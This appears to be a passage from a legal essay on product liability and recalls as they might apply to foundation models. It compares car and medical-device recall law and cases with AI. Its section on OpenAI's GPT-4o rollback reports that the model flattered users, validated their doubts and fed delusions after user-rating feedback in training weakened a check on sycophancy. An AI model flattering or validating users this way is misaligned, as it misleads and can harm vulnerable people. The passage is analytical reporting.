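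The duty to warn still applies, in a weaker form. As Steenson notes, a seller without records of its buyers may have to rely on the public media. A prominent notice on the download page and a message to known commercial users would probably be reasonable. The European Union's directive also allows for a manufacturer's loss of control over its product, so a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for it.

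A developer that gives up the power to repair its model thus has fewer duties after release. The law could offset this with stricter scrutiny of the release itself. A plaintiff might argue that a careful developer would have offered only hosted access until it knew more about how the model failed, and then released the weights.

### The rollback and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI began sending the sycophantic GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported "outright delusions". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

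OpenAI attributes the problem to combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

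OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The update's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the uncorrected update for about three days. OpenAI also promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and to describe known limitations when it announces updates.

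This record would give a plaintiff fairly good evidence that OpenAI had constructive knowledge before the launch, since it knew of the general risk and had no specific test for it. From 27 April it had actual knowledge. But it then responded quickly, and a plaintiff would struggle to argue that the rollback was careless.

The original GPT-4o stayed available much longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it within 24 hours because many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Someone harmed after the model's return could argue that OpenAI supplied it again despite knowing this and having shown that it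 could switch the model off. OpenAI (2026) later explained the decision by saying that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that the newer model's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A jury weighing the design's risks and benefits would have to decide whether that attachment was a benefit or part of the risk.

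Business customers kept the model longer. Companies and schools could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave integrators about three months' notice that one chat version would end on 16 February. But two versions dated August and November 2024 will stay available through the API until 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, half its stated minimum for generally available models. The announcement gives no reason for the shorter period.

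Those two versions predate the April 2025 update, so they never had its particular fault. But if they share the weakness OpenAI admitted in handling delusions, people using other firms' products remained exposed to it long after most ChatGPT users had moved to newer models.

### Whether a fix can prove the earlier defect

In federal court, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely protects a developer whose lawyers worry that fixing a model will look like an admission of fault. A patient who sues cannot use a later improvement to prove a defect, negligence or the need for a warning, but she can use it to contradict a witness or to answer a claim that no fix was feasible.

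The rule gives AI developers limited protection because it covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose the developer releases a retrained model in June, but the pharmacy's software stays on the old version until September. A patient hurt in August can tell the jury about the June repair. Many federal courts also apply the rule only to the repair itself, not to the investigation behind it. In those courts, OpenAI might be able to exclude its April rollback as proof of a defect, but not its published explanation of what went wrong.

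In *Ault*, the California decision that allows evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, the plaintiff blamed a crash on an aluminium-alloy gearbox. The manufacturer had since switched to malleable iron. The state's evidence code excludes evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and the court held that a strict liability claim involves neither. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California's state courts, where *Ault* would apply to any strict liability claims that survive. The Soelberg estate's case is in federal court, where OpenAI can rely on Rule 407.

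Letting injured patients use a fix as evidence probably does little to discourage a developer from repairing a failure that keeps hurting people. Suppose a $20 million fix would prevent $50 million of patients' losses in its first year. If patients recover 60% of their losses, the fix saves the developer $30 million in liability that year. Suppose also that ten patients injured the previous year are still suing over $50 million of losses, and that evidence of the fix would raise their recovery from 60% to 70%. The developer would then owe them another $5 million, but it would still save $5 million overall. It would have a reason to delay only if the evidence raised recovery by more than 20 percentage points.

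The California court was therefore probably right that mass manufacturers won't skip worthwhile repairs to avoid creating evidence. I worry more about how developers describe the repairs. A developer can include a fix in a general update and announce only "improved reliability", leaving integrators on the old version unaware that they should switch. A court could reasonably treat that omission as a breach of the duty to warn under section 10.

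Under the European Union's product liability directive, an update does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. Courts should consider a recall when they assess whether a product is defective, but should not presume a defect from the recall alone.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

No American agency appears to have a general power to order the recall of a foundation model, so the part of section 11 that depends on a government order will rarely help the pharmacy patient. The European Commission does have such a power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that the developer of a general-purpose model do any of the following, where necessary and appropriate:

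- comply with its duties under the Act, including the duty to document the model for integrators
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Before making a request under Article 93, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that doesn't comply with a request can face the same fines as one that breaks the documentation rules.

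The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under Article 93.

The Commission would probably not start with the pharmacy's model because of ten serious injuries a year. Systemic risks under the Act come from the most capable models and have large-scale effects, for example on public health or safety. The Commission could more easily ask the developer to improve its documentation, so that integrators would at least learn about the failure. If it did order a recall, the developer could shut down a hosted model within a day, but copies that others had downloaded would keep running.

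## Car recalls: when manufacturers repair known defects

The United States has a federal recall law for cars but no equivalent for foundation models. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act has regulated the safety of cars and their parts since 1966. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair them for free, whether or not anyone has sued. The history of these recalls shows what makes manufacturers repair known defects and what lets them delay.

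### How a recall works

The Act defines a defect broadly, as a flaw in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one. In a 1975 case about wheels that collapsed on General Motors (GM) pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause. A similar rule would suit foundation models, because developers often can't say exactly why a model fails.

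The procedure has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer determines that a safety-related defect exists, or NHTSA does so after an investigation.
2. The manufacturer reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days.
3. It writes to owners within 60 days of the report and offers a free remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim notice and writes again later.
4. It reports how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

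The five days for reporting a defect start when the manufacturer determines that one exists, but it can't gain time by avoiding that determination. NHTSA and the courts treat a manufacturer as having determined what it should have concluded from its evidence. According to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the report must also include a chronology summarising the warranty claims, field reports and other information behind the determination, with the dates on which the manufacturer received them. An injured driver's lawyer would otherwise have to fight for much of this information in discovery.

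Parts makers have reporting duties too. If only one carmaker installed the defective part, a report from either company is enough. If several did, the parts maker must report on the part, and each carmaker must report on its own cars. The parts maker must also name every carmaker that bought the part.

Congress added an early warning system in 2000, after tread separations on Firestone tyres caused many deaths in Ford Explorers. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put it into effect. Manufacturers now regularly send the agency data such as injury claims, complaints and warranty claims, even when they don't believe there is a defect.

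A manufacturer that reports late can face civil penalties. The maximum for a related series of violations was $35 million in 2014. Congress raised it to $105 million in 2015, and inflation adjustments had brought it to about $139 million by 2025.

### How many cars get repaired

In 2025 there were 997 recalls covering 31.3 million vehicles and items of equipment, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). A recall only obliges the manufacturer to offer a repair, and many owners never take it up. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that 62.1% of the light vehicles recalled by major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report. The rate depends heavily on the car's age and how soon a remedy is available.

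| Type of recall | Recall years | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest car up to 3 years old | 2018–2022 | 84.1% |
| Oldest car 4 to 9 years old | 2018–2022 | 62.6% |
| Oldest car 10 years or older | 2018–2022 | 34.2% |
| Remedy available within 60 days | 2010–2022 | about 67% |
| Remedy available after more than a year | 2010–2022 | about 45% |

Newer cars are more likely to be repaired after a recall because they go back to dealers for warranty work, and the dealers know who bought them. Older cars change hands, and their owners take them elsewhere for service. Delays in providing a remedy probably lower the repair rate because owners who are told to wait lose interest, though NHTSA can't separate this from other effects of a parts shortage. Delays are also more common in the largest recalls. From 2021 to 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79% of vehicle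 recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

Software updates sent over the air avoid most of these problems. Manufacturers used them as all or part of the remedy in recalls covering 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. The robotaxi company Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in a 2025 recall within 13 days. Most manufacturers couldn't do this as quickly, because Waymo owns its cars and doesn't need anyone's permission to update them.

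### The GM ignition switch

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

GM knew by 2004 that Chevrolet Cobalts were stalling in this way. Its engineers considered several changes in 2005, but the company rejected them because none had an "acceptable business case". By one estimate, a better switch would have cost about 90 cents more per car. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that owners take heavy items off their key rings.

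GM's board later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. He reported in 2014 that engineers had classified the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue because they had not realised that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 report on a crash that killed two teenagers, and GM had a copy in its files. NHTSA considered opening an investigation that year but decided against it.

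In 2006, the engineer who had approved the original switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number. The new switch made cars safer, but the unchanged part number left GM's investigators puzzled for years about why the airbag failures seemed to affect only older models.

Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued GM, and their lawyer hired an engineer, who compared old and new switches and discovered that they were different. The lawyer questioned GM's engineer about the difference under oath in April 2013. GM settled the case that autumn, decided on a recall on 31 January 2014, and had recalled about 2.6 million cars by the end of March.

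The compensation fund that GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA imposed the maximum $35 million penalty, and GM agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to resolve a criminal case. Although fixing the switch would have cost only 90 cents a car, the engineers in 2005 didn't weigh that against the cost of deaths, because they thought the defect was a nuisance. A legal penalty for leaving safety defects unrepaired has little effect on people who don't think the defect affects safety. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by recording missing dosage limits as a problem of answer quality.

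### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators to Honda, Toyota, BMW and many other car makers. The inflators contained ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can deteriorate after years of heat and humidity. It may then burn so violently that the metal housing bursts and throws fragments at the people in the car.

A Takata airbag burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama in 2004. Takata called it an anomaly, and neither company started a recall. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008 after more ruptures. A rupture killed an 18-year-old in Oklahoma the following May, and Honda enlarged the recall that summer.

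For years Takata blamed mistakes at particular factories, so car makers recalled only the cars that might contain badly made inflators. When inflators burst in other cars, they had to recall those too. Each car maker could see only the ruptures in its own vehicles and depended on Takata to explain them. When Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, it admitted that it had been giving car makers false test data since about 2000.

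NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2014 and in November demanded that Takata recall driver-side airbags nationwide. Takata refused, arguing that the law requires car makers, not their suppliers, to recall original parts. It relented in May 2015 and declared a defect then thought to affect nearly 34 million vehicles. That November it accepted a consent order with NHTSA, under which an independent monitor oversaw the recalls. They eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States, where ruptures have killed more than two dozen people.

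Manufacturers could not make replacement parts fast enough for all the cars in the Takata recalls. NHTSA therefore ran the recalls as a single programme and directed scarce parts first to the cars at greatest risk, judged partly by their age and exposure to heat and humidity. Repair rates still suffered. At Mercedes-Benz, 12.2% of cars in Takata recalls had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls from 2010 to 2022.

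Takata's position was close to that of a foundation model developer. It was the only company that could have connected all the ruptures with the test results, and it had the most to lose from doing so. The reporting duty for parts makers exists for this situation, but it didn't work when the supplier was willing to lie. The delay finally ended because a regulator could see every car maker's cases and threaten Takata directly.

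### The Ford Pinto

Ford began selling the Pinto in 1970, with the fuel tank behind the rear axle. A rear-end collision could crush or puncture the tank and start a fire. Ford's crash tests had shown the weakness. The appeals court in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) listed several improvements Ford could have made, including a set costing $15.30 per car that would have protected the tank in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

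*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected the popular account that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burn deaths than to make an $11 repair. That account comes largely from a 1977 article in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which publicised a Ford memo comparing $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits. Ford had written the memo for NHTSA, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It covered the whole industry's cars and light trucks, and used the agency's own figure of $200,000 for the social cost of a death. It didn't discuss rear-end collisions or what Ford might have to pay in court, and the *Grimshaw* jury never saw it.

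Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary for a small car, although its record in rear-end fires was worse. This doesn't clear Ford, because the jury had other evidence that managers knew the test results and left out cheap improvements to save money. But the famous memo didn't compare the cost of repairs with the cost of expected lawsuits, so it doesn't prove that manufacturers ignore defects whenever the lawsuits would cost less.

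The *Grimshaw* case began with a 1972 crash that killed a driver, Lily Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In February 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. NHTSA had opened an investigation after the magazine article, and in May it made an initial finding of a defect. Ford disagreed, but in June it announced a recall of 1.5 million cars to fit a plastic shield and a longer filler pipe. The bad publicity, the verdict and the government finding all came within a year, about seven years after the first Pintos went on the road, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the recall.

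### What starts a recall

NHTSA recorded that it influenced 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, or 12%, but these covered half of all the recalled vehicles and equipment. On average, they were about seven times as large as the recalls that manufacturers started without NHTSA's influence.

| Year | Recalls NHTSA influenced | Share of all recalls | Share of recalled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 182 | 28% | 59% |
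| 2015 | 102 | 11% | 72% |
| 2022 | 33 | 3% | 10% |
| 2025 | 123 | 12% | 50% |

These figures suggest that manufacturers start most small recalls themselves, but often start large, expensive ones only under government pressure. The difference may be partly because the agency chooses to investigate defects that affect many cars. The Takata airbag recalls also affected the 2015 figure. Even recalls that the agency did not directly influence may result from government pressure, since a manufacturer may act early to avoid an investigation. Ahmet Colak and Robert Bray's *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?* therefore models recalls as a game between manufacturers and the agency.

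Manufacturers also watch each other's recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 3,000 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that nearly three-quarters came in clusters. The first company to issue a recall in a cluster saw a larger fall in its share price than those that followed. A manufacturer with a known defect therefore has a reason to wait for a competitor to issue a recall first. Shared suppliers could explain some of the clustering, but the difference in share price falls is harder to attribute to them. AI developers whose models have the same weakness might be similarly reluctant to be the first to admit it.

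Private lawsuits can start a recall by uncovering facts that both the manufacturer and the regulator have missed, as the Melton case did. But an injured person's lawyer works for the client, who may gain nothing from warning others. In the Firestone case, some plaintiffs' lawyers noticed the pattern of tread failures by 1996 but didn't tell NHTSA because they feared it would investigate, find no defect and damage their clients' cases. Firestone didn't recall the 6.5 million tyres until August 2000. Confidential settlements can also hide a pattern of failures. The early warning rules reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to report claims that never reach a verdict.

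### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis are a closer comparison for foundation models than ignition switches, because much of their driving behavior comes from training. In each of three recall reports from 2025 and 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This is consistent with a flaw in shared software, and a failure mode in a model's weights would likewise be present in every copy of the model.

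Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had long included a feature to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software in some cars wrongly identified the car as blocking the school bus and directed it to move.

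The first known incident took place on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a fix to every car between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall was essentially a public record of a repair Waymo had already made. The company reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations.

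A completion rate of 100% shows only that every car received the update, and Waymo's repair may not have worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Waymo also issued a recall over how its cars handled roadworks. Some drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven more did so near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June, and reported it to NHTSA on 12 June. All the affected cars had new software by 29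 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but it still had no final fix on 30 November. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) says that nobody reported a collision or injury in the freeway incidents. A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision that happened after a car lost sight of the police officer directing it. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

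Waymo could keep operating without a fix because it could limit where its cars went. It had done this in April, after an empty car slowed down but didn't stop for a flooded road. That same day, the company restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA noted the interim measure but required an amended report describing the final remedy. Recall law can therefore keep an unsolved defect on the record and require the manufacturer to keep working on it, though it can't guarantee a fix.

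A foundation model developer could do the same, for example by using the refusal rule for doses in long conversations until it had a fix. Waymo knows where all its cars are, but the developer would depend on integrators to tell it where its model was being used for doses.

### What carries over to foundation models

NHTSA can combine reports from the whole car industry, and it would be useful for an agency to do the same for models. No single integrator in the pharmacy example sees enough injuries to suspect the model, but if they all had to report injury claims to one agency and name the model, the agency would see about ten a year. A duty like the one for car parts would also require the developer to report the defect and name its integrators, so the agency could check that each of them had been told. But the same model can be in a pharmacy's software, a bank's call centre and a school's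 tutoring app, which have different regulators or none.

Car makers can find owners through state registration records. NHTSA gives this as the main reason that vehicle recalls reach more people than recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. A developer that hosts its model has even better records, because every integrator has an account, but one that has released its weights has poorer records than a tyre maker.

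Even with a hosted model, some integrators would stay on the old version after the developer released a repaired one. Suppose integrators with 62.1% of the pharmacy traffic switched to the retrained model, matching the repair rate for recalled cars. Retraining would then prevent about $31 million of harm a year instead of $50 million. It would still be worth its $20 million cost, but about four of the ten serious injuries would still happen. The developer could prevent those too by retiring the old version, an option that car makers don't have.

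Car law defines safety narrowly enough for one agency to apply the definition. A defect matters if it makes accidents more likely or more dangerous. A missing dosage limit would fit a similar definition for AI, because it can injure someone. False accusations, bad financial advice and leaks of private data would not, although a court might award damages for any of them. If lawmakers extended recall duties to all these harms, developers would probably report so much that the serious cases would be hard to find. A law limited to death and physical injury would leave out many known defects, but regulators could enforce it much sooner.

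Recalling a model would differ from recalling a car mainly in the repair itself. GM could fit a stronger ignition switch without affecting the brakes, but retraining a model can change its behavior in ways nobody intended, much as Waymo's improved predictions led its cars to drive past school buses. A recall law for models would therefore need to require evidence that the repair worked and did no serious damage elsewhere. For the pharmacy's model, showing with 95% confidence that a repair had reduced the failure rate to below one in ten million would take about 30 million long conversations without a failure. Patients and pharmacies produce that many in about three weeks, so the developer could do much of the checking after release if integrators let it examine the conversations and it kept the old version ready in case the repair failed.

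## Medical device recalls, and what happens where liability is removed

Medical devices have their own federal recall system, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People injured by some devices can sue the manufacturer under state law, much as car owners can. People injured by devices that the FDA reviewed more thoroughly before sale have lost most of those claims. Devices therefore allow a comparison that cars don't, between products with state liability and products with most of it removed. The comparison is relevant to AI because some proposals for federal AI law would also replace state rules with federal ones.

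### How a device recall works

A device recall can mean removing a product or correcting it where it is, so a software update can count as a recall. The FDA puts each recall in one of three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, class II means temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III means harm is unlikely. If the pharmacy's refill assistant counted as a device, one serious injury per 50 million long conversations would probably put its recall in class II.

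A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. Unlike the deadline for car makers, this one runs from the manufacturer's own action, so it never starts if the manufacturer does nothing. A separate duty starts when the manufacturer learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report this to the FDA, but the duty doesn't require a repair.

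The FDA can order a recall, after first ordering the manufacturer to stop distribution and offering it a hearing. It has done so four times since Congress granted it the power in 1990, most recently in 1992. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), manufacturers found the problem in 96% of cases. The FDA found the problem in 145 cases and formally requested a recall once.

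The FDA rarely orders a recall because manufacturers nearly always act before it has to, so its power to order one may still be useful as a threat. But the agency can only threaten a manufacturer over a problem it has noticed. It receives 2 to 4 million reports of device problems a year, and some manufacturers don't report. In 2023 an FDA inspector learned that a warming blanket had burned patients and that its maker had not reported the burns. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December.

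GAO found that the FDA often lacked the staff to read manufacturers' progress reports or to visit hospitals and check that a recall had reached them. The agency had started hiring three more people to work on recalls, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the process. In 74% of cases, the FDA missed its target of closing a recall within three months of the manufacturer completing it. Late closures mostly cause confusion, but skipped checks matter more because they leave nobody outside the company knowing whether the repair reached patients.

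The FDA also can't make a manufacturer change its plan for a voluntary recall, even when the agency considers the plan inadequate. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs and consider seeking more authority over these plans. The department accepted the first recommendation and is considering the second.

### Philips's breathing machines

Philips sold ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. Many contained a polyurethane foam to muffle noise. The foam could break down, and patients could then inhale particles or gases from it.

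Philips began receiving complaints about the foam in 2010 and held back more than 3,700 of them from the FDA over 11 years, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. FDA inspectors who visited in 2021 listed at least 14 tests and assessments, the earliest from April 2016, that showed Philips knew of concerns about the foam. Philips has said that the early complaints were limited, that it evaluated them case by case, and that it acted soon after it understood their significance in early 2021.

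Philips announced the recall on 14 June 2021. MedTech Dive reports that US senators later put it at more than 15 million devices. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips had sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam. In the following year the agency received more than 21,000, and by 2024 reports of deaths associated with the machines had passed 500. These reports don't show that the foam caused the deaths, and publicity about a recall prompts people to file reports. But the jump suggests the FDA could have learned little from the earlier reports.

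In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to do more to notify patients of the recall, because many still hadn't heard about it. In April 2024 Philips and the Justice Department agreed to a court-supervised decree that stopped the company from selling new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until it met a list of requirements. Philips also settled with patients and others who had paid for the machines, without admitting fault. It agreed in September 2023 to pay at least $479 million for the cost of the devices, and in April 2024 to pay $1.1 billion for injuries and medical monitoring.

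For years, Philips responded to what it knew with tests and correspondence, but it did not issue a recall or file most of the reports that would have alerted the FDA. State law allowed lawsuits throughout, but the prospect of them didn't change this. As with General Motors' ignition switch, liability gave the company little reason to act while the people handling complaints saw them as separate cases. The lawsuits did produce nearly $1.6 billion for patients and other payers, who receive no money through the FDA's recall process.

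### Two routes to market and two rules on lawsuits

Most new devices that need FDA review before sale go through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without new human trials. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court has cited averages of 20 hours of FDA review for a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours for a premarket approval.

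The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Act has no provision on whether a jury's verdict counts as a requirement.

The patient in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her sue, reasoning that the agency had checked that the pacemaker was equivalent to older devices and had not set safety requirements for its design. Philips's machines also came to market by this route, so patients could bring their claims.

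In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The Court barred his claims, eight to one. It reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. It also treated a state's negligence and strict liability rules as requirements, because a verdict that the catheter should have been safer would require a different catheter. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient whom a design injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' remedies in a law passed to protect them.

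*Riegel* still allows "parallel" claims, in which state law provides damages for a manufacturer's breach of a federal rule. This exception could matter a great deal for known defects, but courts disagree about its scope. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Medtronic had failed to report the known risks of a pain pump to the FDA. The Eighth Circuit had rejected similar claims in *Bryant v. Medtronic* (2010), over defibrillator wires that could fracture inside patients. More than 200,000 people had received those wires before Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007. Medtronic still agreed to pay up to $268 million to settle the litigation, so even dismissed claims kept some value.

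If patients recover 60% of their losses, the developer in the pharmacy example has an expected liability of $30 million a year. A similar rule protecting the developer would reduce that to almost nothing. Only a regulator could then make the $20 million fix worth paying for. If the regulator had a one-in-five chance of catching the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million.

### Whether removing liability makes products less safe

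The split between *Lohr* and *Riegel* offers an imperfect natural experiment. A researcher could compare devices with premarket approval before and after 2008, using 510(k) devices as the control group. But most federal appeals courts that had considered the question were already barring claims over approved devices before 2008, so *Riegel* changed manufacturers' expectations less than it otherwise would have. Approved devices are also riskier than 510(k) devices to begin with. The obvious measures of safety also depend on manufacturers' behavior. A rise in recalls could mean that devices got worse or that manufacturers became more willing to fix them, and a company that faces fewer lawsuits may also hear of fewer injuries.

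*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), examined 113 recalls of the most dangerous kind from 2005 to 2009 and found that 71% involved 510(k) devices and only 19% involved devices with premarket approval. These shares don't show that patients are safer where they can't sue, because far more devices take the 510(k) route. A later study of devices from 2008 to 2017, by Jonathan Dubin and colleagues, found that an individual device with premarket approval was more likely to be recalled than a 510(k) device. Neither study can separate the effect of liability from that of FDA review or of the device's own dangers.

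Small aircraft provide a cleaner test of what happens when liability is removed. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age. It also found evidence that pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

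The aircraft study is a serious argument against assuming that more liability always means more safety, but it applies poorly to the pharmacy patient. A pilot can inspect an old aircraft and stay on the ground in bad weather, while the patient can't see that a number is missing from a message. Integrators could take more care, but they can't repair the model. The study also shows little about how a company would design a product that nobody could ever sue over, because the manufacturers had designed those aircraft at least 18 years earlier, when they still expected to be liable for them.

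### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events.

| Finding | Recall events | Share of 182 |
|---|---|---|
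| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 60% |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 24% |
| Within 12 months of clearance | 79 | 43% |
| Still unresolved in November 2024 | 108 | 59% |

The share of recalls in the first year was about double the rate earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices. These early recalls suggest that many of the defects could have been found before release, which would help a plaintiff prove constructive knowledge. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a study of 903 devices, similarly linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls.

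These are associations, and companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that their devices are more widely used, so more people can notice a failure. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

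Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls. A company that repairs a dangerous error in a routine update would look safer in the data than one that labels the same repair a recall. Most of the 950 devices are also narrow tools, such as programs that read scans, and a foundation model has many more ways to fail. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, so patients can still bring some claims over them under *Lohr*.

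### Repairs under a change plan

A device maker normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than a program that its maker could retrain every month. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The agency finalised guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices at the end of 2024.

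In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

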